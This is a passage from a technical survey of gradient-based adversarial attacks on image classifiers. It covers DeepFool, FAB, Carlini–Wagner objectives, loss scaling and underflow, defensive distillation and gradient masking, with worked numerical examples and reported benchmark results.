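Any rival class could have the nearest boundary, so basic DeepFool needs the gradients of all K logits, which make up the whole Jacobian, at every step. With 1,000 classes, each step takes about 1,000 backward passes, most of them wasted on classes with tiny logits. The attacker can save work by considering only a few candidates, such as the ten rivals with the largest logits. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of candidate classes as one of DeepFool's settings. If the nearest boundary belongs to a class that isn't a candidate, the attack can still succeed, but with a larger perturbation than necessary.

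DeepFool's projection works for any class the attacker chooses, although the CleverHans report describes the attack as one that cannot be targeted. With the target class t fixed in advance, each step needs only ∇z_t − ∇z_y, which takes one backward pass. The attacker then has to update y whenever a third class has the highest logit.

### FAB: staying close to the original image

DeepFool computes each step from the current image without accounting for how far that image already is from x. Croce and Hein corrected this in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) with an attack called FAB, which keeps DeepFool's linear approximation and its choice of the nearest class but differs in three ways.

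The first difference is how each method handles the box constraint. DeepFool projects onto the boundary and then clips the pixels to the valid range, which can move the image off the boundary again. In the linear example, the projection onto the tie between classes 1 and 3 is (−0.05, 0.15). Clipping gives (0, 0.15), where z_1 is 0 and z_3 is −0.15, so the classes are no longer tied. FAB instead finds the closest point that is both on the boundary and inside the box, which here is (0, 0). Computing this point exactly takes little more time than sorting the d features.

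FAB also pulls each step towards the original image, x. It projects both the current image and x onto the same linearised boundary and takes a weighted average of the projections. The weight on x's projection is at most 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, and smaller when the current image is already near the boundary. In the modified example, DeepFool moves from (0.4, 0.8) to (0.3625, 0.7625), whereas FAB (without its overshoot) moves to (0.4075, 0.7175) and then to about (0.370, 0.741). FAB's last point is a tie at a distance of 0.674 from x, compared with 0.689 for DeepFool.

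Finally, FAB keeps searching after it finds an image that the network misclassifies. It records that image, moves 10% of the way back towards x, and continues from there. The search therefore follows the boundary and can find closer adversarial images. It ends with a short search along the line between the closest one and x. The attacker can also restart the procedure from random points.

Croce and Hein tested the attack on an ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones for each dataset. They measured accuracy at five perturbation sizes per network and averaged the results:

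| Dataset and norm | DeepFool | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 58.81% | 46.07% | 45.47% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 | 56.10% | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L-infinity | 35.61% | 26.91% | 27.83% |
| Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 45.69% | 31.75% | 33.24% |

PGD and FAB had 100 restarts on the smaller datasets and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. DeepFool had none, but FAB still reduced accuracy to 36.41% in the second row with only 10 restarts. FAB was clearly the strongest of the three under the L2 norm on small images, while PGD was slightly stronger on the larger photographs. One run of FAB gives the accuracy at every perturbation size, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each.

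Dividing the gap by a gradient also makes the distance independent of the scale of the logits. If the designer multiplies all the logits by a million, the gap and the gradient difference grow by the same factor, so the distance stays the same. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, however, can round to zero under such scaling. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that PGD with this loss left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million cut that figure to 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps, while FAB cut it to 0.3% without any adjustment.

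For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein proposed a targeted version of FAB that always projects onto the boundary between the correct class and a fixed class t. It needs only one gradient per step, regardless of the number of classes. Any misclassification counts as a success, so t only guides the search. The attacker first sets t to the most likely wrong class, then uses the next most likely ones for the restarts. In later tests with several targets, this version almost always beat the full version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always did worse on MNIST. Croce and Hein also included FAB in AutoAttack.

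### What the distance proves

The linearised distance is exact if the logits are linear throughout the ball around x whose radius is that distance. This always holds for a linear classifier, and it holds for a ReLU network when the whole ball lies inside one linear region. It is not enough for the line from x to the solution to stay inside the region, because the decision boundary could be closer in another direction.

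In the modified example, the hidden unit switches on at x_2 = 0.75, only 0.25 away from x, so the estimate of 0.671 is not exact. The true smallest distance is 0.673, to the point (0.375, 0.75) where the boundary bends. The error would be much larger if the hidden unit lowered z_1 by 3·ReLU(x_2 − 0.75) instead of raising it. The nearest point on the boundary would then be (0.775, 0.95), at a distance of 0.503. DeepFool would still move to (0.4, 0.8) and stop there, because the network already predicts class 2 at that point, so its perturbation would be a third longer than necessary.

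The linear solution is therefore only a starting point in a deep network, where it can be too short or too long. The distance from x to any image that the network misclassifies is an upper bound on the smallest distance, since a closer misclassified image may exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool is greedy and might miss the smallest perturbation, though they believed its results were good approximations. Croce and Hein's tests were less encouraging. In one L2 case, the network's accuracy was 91.4 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack.

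Guaranteeing that no adversarial image exists within a certain distance requires a proof. Exact methods can provide one for small ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-hard and these methods do not scale to large networks. Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For example, *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Roli and colleagues, 2021) combines projected gradient steps with a perturbation budget that changes during the search. It reports perturbations that were, on average, equal to or smaller than those of the attacks it was compared with in almost all tests.

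### Beating every rival at once

To reach a chosen class t, the attacker has to make z_t larger than every other logit. In the linear approximation, each rival k contributes one inequality:

(∇z_t − ∇z_k) · δ ≥ z_k − z_t for every k ≠ t

Minimising ‖δ‖₂² under these conditions is a convex quadratic programme, so standard software finds its global minimum. The box constraint only adds more linear inequalities, so it causes no difficulty. Using the L-infinity norm instead gives a linear programme. MLA-LP, one of the attacks in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024), takes this approach.

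The extra condition makes no difference for class 2 in the linear example, because class 3 has a much lower logit at (0.4, 0.8), but it matters for class 3. If we ignore the box, the closest tie between classes 1 and 3 is at (−0.05, 0.15), but class 2 has the largest logit there. An attacker who deals with one rival at a time would next project onto the tie between classes 2 and 3, arriving at (−0.1, 0.05) after a total perturbation of length 1.188. The quadratic programme handles both rivals together and gives δ = (−1, −0.5), of length 1.118, which leads to a tie between all three classes at (0, 0). This point is also a corner of the box, and the attacker can make class 3 tie there but can never make it win with valid pixel values.

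The solution is always a sum of the gradient differences with weights that are zero or positive, and a rival gets a positive weight only if it ties with the target at the solution. Here, δ = 0.3 · (−3, −1) + 0.1 · (−1, −2). The attacker can therefore solve for K − 1 weights instead of d pixel changes, which for an MNIST digit means 9 unknowns instead of 784. In *JMA*, Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this kind of duality to reduce the linearised problem to non-negative least squares, a standard problem with fast solvers. In theory their attack takes one step, but in practice they sometimes had to recompute the Jacobian and repeat it. On ordinary single-label classifiers, they reported results comparable to the best existing attacks in much less computing time.

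### Prescribing the output exactly

An attacker may also want particular probabilities. Since the softmax depends only on differences between logits, fixing all the probabilities amounts to fixing K − 1 differences. Suppose that the attacker wants z_2 − z_1 = 0 and z_2 − z_3 = 3 in the linear example. The probabilities would then be 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, an even split between classes 1 and 2 with class 3 about where it started. At x the differences are −1.5 and 2, so they must rise by 1.5 and 1:

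−2δ_1 + δ_2 = 1.5 and δ_1 + 2δ_2 = 1

The solution is δ = (−0.4, 0.7), of length 0.806. The second condition makes the perturbation longer than the 0.671 needed for a tie alone. The new point, (0.6, 1.2), is outside the box, so this output is also impossible inside the box. The highest value of z_2 − z_3 at a valid tie between classes 1 and 2 is 2.5, at (0.5, 1).

With more features than conditions, infinitely many perturbations satisfy the equations. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the gradient differences, and r the list of required changes. The shortest solution is

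δ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ r

provided that the rows of A are linearly independent. The matrix that multiplies r is called the pseudoinverse of A. If two rows are almost parallel, asking their differences to change by different amounts can require an enormous perturbation, far outside the range where the linear approximation holds.

*Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) describes a way to use the pseudoinverse when the attacker cares only about the predicted class. The attacker considers every output in which the target class has the largest logit, computes the shortest perturbation for each, and chooses the output that needs the least change. This is the quadratic programme again, with the outputs as the unknowns. The resulting perturbation may miss the target class on the real network, so the attacker keeps its direction and tries a range of lengths. In a second version, the attacker takes only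 a fraction of each solution, recomputes the Jacobian, and solves again with the box constraint included.

Beerens and Higham's contribution is to limit each pixel's change in proportion to its brightness, so a black background stays black and only the ink changes. In one of their examples, the network classifies a handwritten 7 as an 8 after such a change. DeepFool's version of the same image has visible smears in the background.

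All of these methods store the Jacobian, or at least one row per condition. This is easy for a network that classifies ten digits. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) gives the example of an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. An autoencoder for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has almost a trillion entries.

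### Several labels at once

Conditions on many outputs arise in multi-label classification, where one photograph can contain a person, a dog and a car. The network usually gives each label its own probability through a sigmoid and reports every label above 0.5. An attacker might want to remove "person" without changing the other labels.

*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) tests six attacks on a version of Inception v3 trained for the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs. One attack, ML-DP, extends DeepFool by linearising the conditions on all the labels and solving them with the pseudoinverse, repeating this for up to 20 steps. Another, ML-CW, uses gradient descent to minimise the perturbation's size plus a penalty for each unmet condition. In the main test, the attacker had to make the classifier add one label, remove another and leave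 the other 18 unchanged on each of 1,000 images.

| Dataset and attack | Requested changes that failed | Root-mean-square perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, ML-DP | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| VOC 2007, ML-CW | 5.0% | 2.4 |
| VOC 2012, ML-DP | 87.5% | 10.2 |
| VOC 2012, ML-CW | 1.7% | 2.4 |

The linear method produced perturbations over four times as large and still mostly failed. Song and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of satisfying many linear conditions together, but their formulas suggest two more specific causes. First, the pseudoinverse turns every inequality into an equation, so it also pushes the 18 labels that should stay the same towards the threshold. Second, ML-DP linearises the probabilities instead of the logits. At a sigmoid output of 0.99, the slope is so small that the linear approximation predicts the logit must fall by 49.5 to bring the output down to 0.5, when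 a fall of 4.6 is enough.

Tondi and colleagues keep the inequalities. They report that JMA can change up to 10 of 20 labels as the attacker wishes, and that no earlier attack could do this. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Song and colleagues' results for the extreme case of trying to reverse all 20 labels. On VOC 2012, ML-CW failed on only 5.2% of the labels, though with a perturbation of about 10. But that error rate averages about one wrong label per image, so ML-CW may rarely have produced the exact set of labels the attacker wanted.

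### An ordered list of classes

An attacker can also choose the order in which the network ranks its top classes. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. A ranking of moderate, low and minimal risk looks plausible, whereas one that mixes low and very high risk might arouse suspicion. With five classes and the list 2, 3, 1, the conditions are z_2 > z_3, z_3 > z_1, z_1 > z_4 and z_1 > z_5. With 1,000 classes there are 999 such conditions, however long the list is, and linearising them in the pixels would require the whole Jacobian.

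Paniagua and colleagues avoid this by solving the quadratic programme at the network's last layer. The logits are exactly linear in the features that enter this layer, so the conditions need no approximation, and the solver finds the closest features that produce the required order. One backward pass then gives a step in the pixels that moves the image's features towards these target features. The attacker repeats both stages at each step. However, the closest features need not correspond to the closest image.

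The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with five random target lists per photograph. With 60 steps on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, QuadAttacK produced the exact top ten in 99.8% of attempts, while the best earlier method did so in 10.0%. For lists of 20 classes, QuadAttacK's success rate was 25.5% on ResNet-50 and 59.6% on ViT-B, a transformer. For a single target class with 30 steps on ResNet-50, both methods succeeded in 99.9% of attempts with perturbations of nearly the same size, so the quadratic programme offered little benefit there.

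## Probabilities, logits or margins: which output to differentiate

An attacker who wants a single target class can get a direction from one backward pass, but must first choose which output to increase. Each of the usual choices has a gradient that is a weighted sum of rows of J_z, and the choices differ in which rows are included and how large the weights are.

### Which gradients shrink

Let t be the target class and m the class with the largest logit among the others. An untargeted attacker raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct class y, since there is no target class.

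| Number to raise | Gradient | Total weight on the differences |
|---|---|---|
| Logit z_t | ∇z_t | no differences |
| Margin z_t − z_m | ∇z_t − ∇z_m | 1 |
| log p_t | Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k) | 1 − p_t |
| Probability p_t | p_t Σ_{k≠t} p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k) | p_t (1 − p_t) |
| Untargeted loss L(x, y) | Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y) | 1 − p_y |

Suppose a network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the target a probability of 0.000001. The total weight is then about 0.000001 for p_t, 0.01 for the untargeted loss, and almost 1 for log p_t. At the start of a targeted attack on a saturated network, the gradient of log p_t therefore has nearly its full weight and is close to the margin gradient ∇z_t − ∇z_y. It shrinks only after the attack has succeeded and p_t approaches 1. The untargeted loss has its weakest gradient at the start, when the network is most confident in the correct class.

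These factors matter because computers round small numbers and because some attackers weigh the gradient against a penalty on the size of the perturbation. In exact arithmetic, an attacker who takes steps of fixed length could ignore them.

### Rounding errors in a confident network

Multiplying all the logits in the three-class example by 20 leaves every prediction unchanged. At x = (1, 0.5) the logits become 40, 10 and −30, so p_2 is about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and p_3 about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The exact gradient of the untargeted loss is tiny, but it still points along (−2, 1), towards the nearest decision boundary.

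Software typically computes this gradient by weighting the three rows by p_1 − 1, p_2 and p_3. A 32-bit number can store 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but it holds only about seven significant digits, so p_1 rounds to exactly 1. The weight p_1 − 1 becomes zero and the term in w_1 disappears. The remaining gradient is almost entirely p_2 times the gradient of z_2, which points along (0, 1). An attacker who takes L2 steps in this direction gets stuck at (1, 1), where the network still predicts class 1. The sign step is still (−1, 1), but only because class 3 happens to add a tiny negative number to the first entry.

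If we multiply the original logits by 100 instead, p_2 is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so p_2 becomes zero, which is called underflow. All three weights are then zero, so the attacker doesn't move.

| Number to raise | Original logits | Logits × 20, in 32 bits | Logits × 100, in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin z_2 − z_1 | (−2, 1) | (−40, 20) | (−200, 100) |
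| log p_2 | (−1.572, 0.846) | (−40, 20) | (−200, 100) |
| Probability p_2 | (−0.280, 0.151) | (−3.7, 1.9) × 10⁻¹² | (0, 0) |
| Untargeted loss L(x, 1) | (−0.428, 0.154) | (0, 1.9) × 10⁻¹² | (0, 0) |

The row for log p_2 assumes that the software computes the logarithm directly from the logits. If it computes p_2 first, p_2 can round to zero, and the gradient is lost.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that underflow occurs when the gap between the two largest logits reaches about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. The term for the correct class becomes zero at a much smaller gap, about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic.

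Real networks can have gaps this large. Yu and Xu found gaps in the thousands on a defended CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of that network's cross-entropy gradient was zero. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images. Their APGD attack lowered it only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with a loss based on differences between logits.

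### Seven objectives

The size of the gradient also matters when the attacker adds a penalty for distance. Carlini and Wagner looked for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

where f is a function meant to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. The constant c multiplies f here, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance, so a larger c now pushes harder towards the target.

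They compared seven choices of f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. To keep each pixel valid, they wrote it as ½(tanh(w_i) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real w_i, and searched over w. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to recent gradients, because it was faster than ordinary gradient descent and found equally good solutions. They chose c for each image using 20 steps of binary search.

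| Objective f | Random target: success | Random target: distance | Hardest target: success | Hardest target: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss on t | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Largest other probability minus p_t, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Smoothed version of the same | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| 0.5 − p_t, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| A logarithm involving p_t | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
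| Largest other logit minus z_t, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Smoothed version of the same | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The distances are averages over successful attacks only, so the low figures for the three objectives with low success rates mostly reflect easy images. The printed formula for the fifth objective is probably a misprint, because it takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive. This makes the results for that objective hard to interpret. Among the objectives that always succeeded, the logit margin gave the smallest distances. The other methods tested for keeping pixels valid made little difference to the results of the best objectives.

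In the linear example with the logit margin, the best perturbation towards class 2 at c = 0.3 is (−0.3, 0.15), which covers only half the distance to the tie. At c = 0.6 it reaches the tie. A larger c has the same exact solution because f is zero beyond the tie, but the optimizer can overshoot it. Multiplying the logits by 20 lowers the required c to 0.03, so the search for c compensates for the scale of the logits. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but less efficiently. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases.

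### Why the logit margin did better

Carlini and Wagner attributed the results to using a single c throughout the search. If the gradient of f is tiny at the original image, c has to be huge for the search to move at all. Once the gradient has grown, the same c leaves the distance penalty with almost no effect. They measured an average gradient size of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For the objective 0.5 − p_t, the average c was a million.

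This fits the formula for p_t, whose gradient contains the factor p_t. That factor grows about 500,000-fold during the search, from one in a million to 0.5. But they applied the same argument to the cross-entropy loss on the target and attributed the measured sizes to it. The total weight in that gradient is 1 − p_t, which only halves during the same search, from almost 1 at the original image to about 0.5 at a tie between two leading classes.

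Cross-entropy reached every random target, while 0.5 − p_t reached only 55% of them. However, cross-entropy's distances were about 25% larger than those of the logit margin. One likely reason is that cross-entropy's gradient is still strong at the boundary, so a c that is slightly too large pushes the image further into the target class. The logit margin is cut off at the boundary, so only the distance penalty acts there, and it pulls the image back. Carlini and Wagner didn't test this explanation.

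### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Their L2 attack uses the logit margin with one extra parameter, κ:

f(x′) = max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing by raising the target logit past a tie with the largest other logit, while with κ = 20 the attacker gains until the target logit leads by 20. Like PGD, the attack can run from several random starting points near the original image.

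The attack succeeded on every image tested. For the easiest target class, its average L2 distance was 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. On Inception v3, the distance was 0.32 for an untargeted attack, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. With a random target, it was 0.96 on Inception v3 and 1.76 on MNIST. The MNIST figure is about half the one in the comparison of objectives, perhaps because that comparison used squared distances. If so, the 25% disadvantage of cross-entropy is about 12% in unsquared distance.

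The L-infinity norm needs a different penalty. It depends only on the largest change, so its derivative is zero for every other change, even one almost as large. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillated between reducing one large change and reducing another. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

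### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation as a way to protect any classifier. The designer first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The designer then uses this network's probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, and removes the division when the second network is deployed.

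Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T during training, so the network learns logits about T times larger. With T = 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. After training, the division is removed, so the softmax gives almost all the probability to one class, and the other probabilities usually round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the original tests, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

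Carlini and Wagner found that the earlier attacks failed for several reasons:

- **L-BFGS:** The gradient of the loss on the target rounded to zero. By the formula for log p_t it should not have, so the software must have lost it by rounding the probability before taking the logarithm. The attack works with the logit margin, or if the attacker divides the logits by T again.
- **DeepFool:** They gave the same reason, but it can apply only if the attacker uses probabilities. With logits, the ratio of the gap to the gradient does not depend on scale.
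- **Fast gradient sign:** The gradients were again almost always zero, but dividing the logits by T did not make the attack work. They could not explain this.
- **JSMA with probabilities:** The derivatives of p_t rounded to zero, so the saliency map contained no information.
- **JSMA with logits:** The derivatives did not vanish, so they blamed the equal weight that the map gives to all competing classes.

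They argued that distillation makes this problem worse for JSMA with logits by enlarging the logits, but enlargement alone can't be the cause. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every score by 10,000 and leaves the signs of a_i and b_i unchanged, so the attacker chooses the same pixels in the same order. Distillation must also have changed the relative sizes or directions of the logit gradients.

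Carlini and Wagner's attacks, all based on the logit margin, succeeded against distilled networks on every image under all three norms. Distillation raised the average L2 distance for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, although the CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of only −0.05 between temperature and distance.

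Attackers could also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial images on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. All of them transferred with κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 was enough for nearly all images to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, to remove the influence of scale altogether. Let z_(1), z_(2) and so on be the logits in descending order. The untargeted loss is

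DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

In the three-class example, the loss equals −1.5/3.5, or about −0.43. Multiplying the logits by 20 or 100 scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly, and becomes positive when another class has the highest logit.

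Multiplying the logits by a positive constant usually doesn't affect an attack on an ordinary margin loss, because steps of fixed length depend only on the gradient's direction. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss has an advantage when the scale varies with the input. If a network multiplied its logits by a positive factor s(x), the gradient of the margin loss would include a misleading term from the change in s(x), but the gradient of DLR would not.

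However, including the third logit has the drawback of turning the DLR gradient away from the margin gradient. In the example, the DLR gradient points along (−1, 2), 37 degrees from the margin gradient, because the attacker can also raise the loss by lowering the class 3 logit. The angle shrinks to zero as the attacker approaches the boundary and the numerator goes to zero.

The targeted form is

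DLR(x, y, t) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator includes the fourth logit because, with the old denominator, the loss would be exactly −1 everywhere nearby when y has the largest logit and t the third largest, and its gradient would be zero. The numerator compares t only with y, so an attacker can raise this loss above zero while some third class has the largest logit. That is enough in AutoAttack, where any wrong answer counts, but an attacker who needs class t in particular has to check that the classifier predicts it.

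DLR was the best loss in the APGD tests on classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks, leaving 48.53% accuracy on average, compared with 49.46% for the logit margin. On individual networks, the margin loss left up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than DLR, and never more than 5 points less. For networks trained to resist L2 attacks, Croce and Hein found only slight differences between the losses. The targeted form of DLR, run with nine targets, did better than five runs of the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case by 12.5 points.

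### Rescaling the cross-entropy

An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits before the softmax. Dividing them helps against an overconfident network, but multiplying them helps against some others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tested GAIRAT, a defence that weights some training images more than others, and found that multiplying the logits by 10 made PGD stronger. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger factors tended to reduce the accuracy of GAIRAT and a similar defence called MAIL, but not always that of the paper's own method. AutoAttack reduced that method's accuracy further than any of the factors did.

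Yu and Xu proposed choosing a new factor at each step. Their loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the gap becomes 1, and then computes the ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient calculation treats the divisor as a constant. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.06% with MIFPE.

Underflow explains that result, but MIFPE also improves attacks on networks whose gaps are far too small for underflow. Yu and Xu attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors. One of their own tests casts doubt on this explanation. When they ran PGD with cross-entropy on a network with gaps below 10, the measured accuracy was almost the same in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64 bits than in 32, so if they were the main problem, the extra precision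 should have lowered the measured accuracy.

Rescaling also changes the exact gradient, because it changes how the softmax divides weight among the rival classes. At (0.42, 0.79) in the three-class example, where classes 1 and 2 are nearly tied, cross-entropy gives class 3 about 12% of the weight on the rivals. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 20, which leaves class 3 with almost none. MIFPE therefore behaves like the margin loss near a boundary. This could explain why Yu and Xu saw some cross-entropy attacks stall just short of the boundary while MIFPE attacks crossed it.

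### The 2025 analysis of rounding errors

MIFPE's gap of 1 was an empirical choice. Yu and colleagues looked for the best gap, s, in theory. They assumed that the rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so the relative error is smallest when the part of the gradient that matters to the attacker is largest. Let q_k be the probabilities after rescaling, q_(1) the largest of them, and c the factor that multiplies the logits. The number to make large depends on the phase of the attack:

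| Phase of the attack | Number to make large | Best gap s |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, network still correct | c (1 − q_(1)) | an intermediate value |
| Untargeted, network already wrong | c · q_(1) | as large as possible without underflow |
| Targeted, class t not yet reached | c (q_(1) − q_t) | as large as possible without underflow |
| Targeted, class t reached | c (1 − q_(1)) | an intermediate value |

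In the three-class example, the best gap for an untargeted attack is about 1.12, and with two classes it is always about 1.28. Both are so close to 1 that little improvement over MIFPE is possible. For a targeted attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives a gap of 103.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. At that scale the gradient of log p_t is almost equal to the margin gradient. This agrees with the earlier formulas, in which the gradient of log p_t does not shrink when the network is confident in another class.

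The assumption about rounding is questionable, since multiplying by c enlarges the rounding error in 1 − q_(1) by the same factor as the number itself. Yu and colleagues nevertheless built a loss, T-MIFPE, on this analysis. It recomputes the best gap before every step and then applies cross-entropy to the rescaled logits.

T-MIFPE's developers tested it with 100 steps of PGD and one random seed. In every row of their results, it lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy did. On the CIFAR-10 network that best resisted L-infinity attacks, accuracy was 65.95% under T-MIFPE and 67.96% under cross-entropy. RobustBench reports 65.87% for the same network, using an ensemble of attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps. T-MIFPE never beat MIFPE by more than 0.2 percentage points, and MIFPE was slightly better on both ImageNet networks. GAMA-PGD, a competing attack with the same number of steps, beat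 T-MIFPE on both ImageNet networks and on two of the three CIFAR-100 networks. These are the developers' own results, and they cover only untargeted attacks, although half of the analysis concerns targeted ones.

### Where each loss falls short

Differentiating a single logit ignores all the rival classes. The margin includes only the strongest rival, so its gradient changes abruptly when another class overtakes that rival. Untargeted DLR uses at most three logits while the network is still correct. Cross-entropy uses all the logits, but their scale determines how much each rival counts, and a large scale can make the gradient vanish. MIFPE and T-MIFPE set the scale by fixing a gap between logits, but no single gap is known to be best for every network.

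Selected results from Yu and colleagues show how the ranking changes. The numbers are the accuracy remaining after 100 steps of PGD with each loss, except in the last column, which gives the RobustBench figure. YOPO and MMA are forms of adversarial training.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
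| CIFAR-10, YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

The margin loss is slightly stronger than cross-entropy on the first network but weaker on the other three. On the MMA network, each of the four losses leaves accuracy at least 7 points higher than the ensemble does.

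Yu and Xu argue that the margin and DLR losses weaken attacks because they leave out logits. In one experiment, PGD became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient, though the results varied by little more than a percentage point. They removed logits by raising the scale until the smaller probabilities underflowed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of logits from that of the scale.

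AutoAttack includes attacks that use the cross-entropy and targeted DLR losses. Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on 49 deterministic networks. Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was as much as 89 percentage points higher than under the best attack in the ensemble, while the largest gap for targeted DLR was under 12 points. But on all nine tests of classifiers with random components, cross-entropy reduced accuracy more than untargeted DLR did.

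## When the gradient misleads

A better loss does not help an attacker whose derivatives are zero, random or wrong. Every attack that follows a gradient relies on four premises:

- The network is differentiable, so a gradient exists at x.
- The software computes this gradient correctly.
- The gradient describes the network over the whole length of a step.
- Steps that improve the objective locally lead in the end to an adversarial example.

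If any of these is false, the attack can fail on a network that is not robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients are useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist near the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design of a defence makes unavoidable.

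### A staircase has no slope

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel down to one decimal place before passing the image to the network. For a single pixel x, let r(x) be the rounded value, and let the target's margin over the correct class be

m(x) = 10 · r(x) − 6.5

At x = 0.66, r(x) is 0.6 and the margin is −0.5, so the network gives the correct class. The margin is constant between 0.6 and 0.7, so its derivative is zero and a gradient step leaves the pixel unchanged. But raising the pixel by 0.04 lifts r(x) to 0.7 and the margin to 0.5, which produces the target class. Finite differences over a short distance also give zero, since the margin is the same at 0.65 and 0.67, but comparing 0.61 with 0.71 gives a slope of 10.

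Athalye and colleagues get around such steps by running the real network forwards but replacing the staircase with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. Here r(x) is close to x, so the attacker can use x as the replacement. Its derivative is 1, which makes the estimated slope of the margin 10. In four steps of 0.01, the attacker reaches 0.70.

The forward pass has to stay exact. If the attacker replaced r(x) with x in both the forward and backward passes, the computed margin at 0.66 would be 0.1 and the attack would stop at once, although the real network still classifies the input correctly. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement in both passes made the attack many times less effective on one defence and completely ineffective on another.

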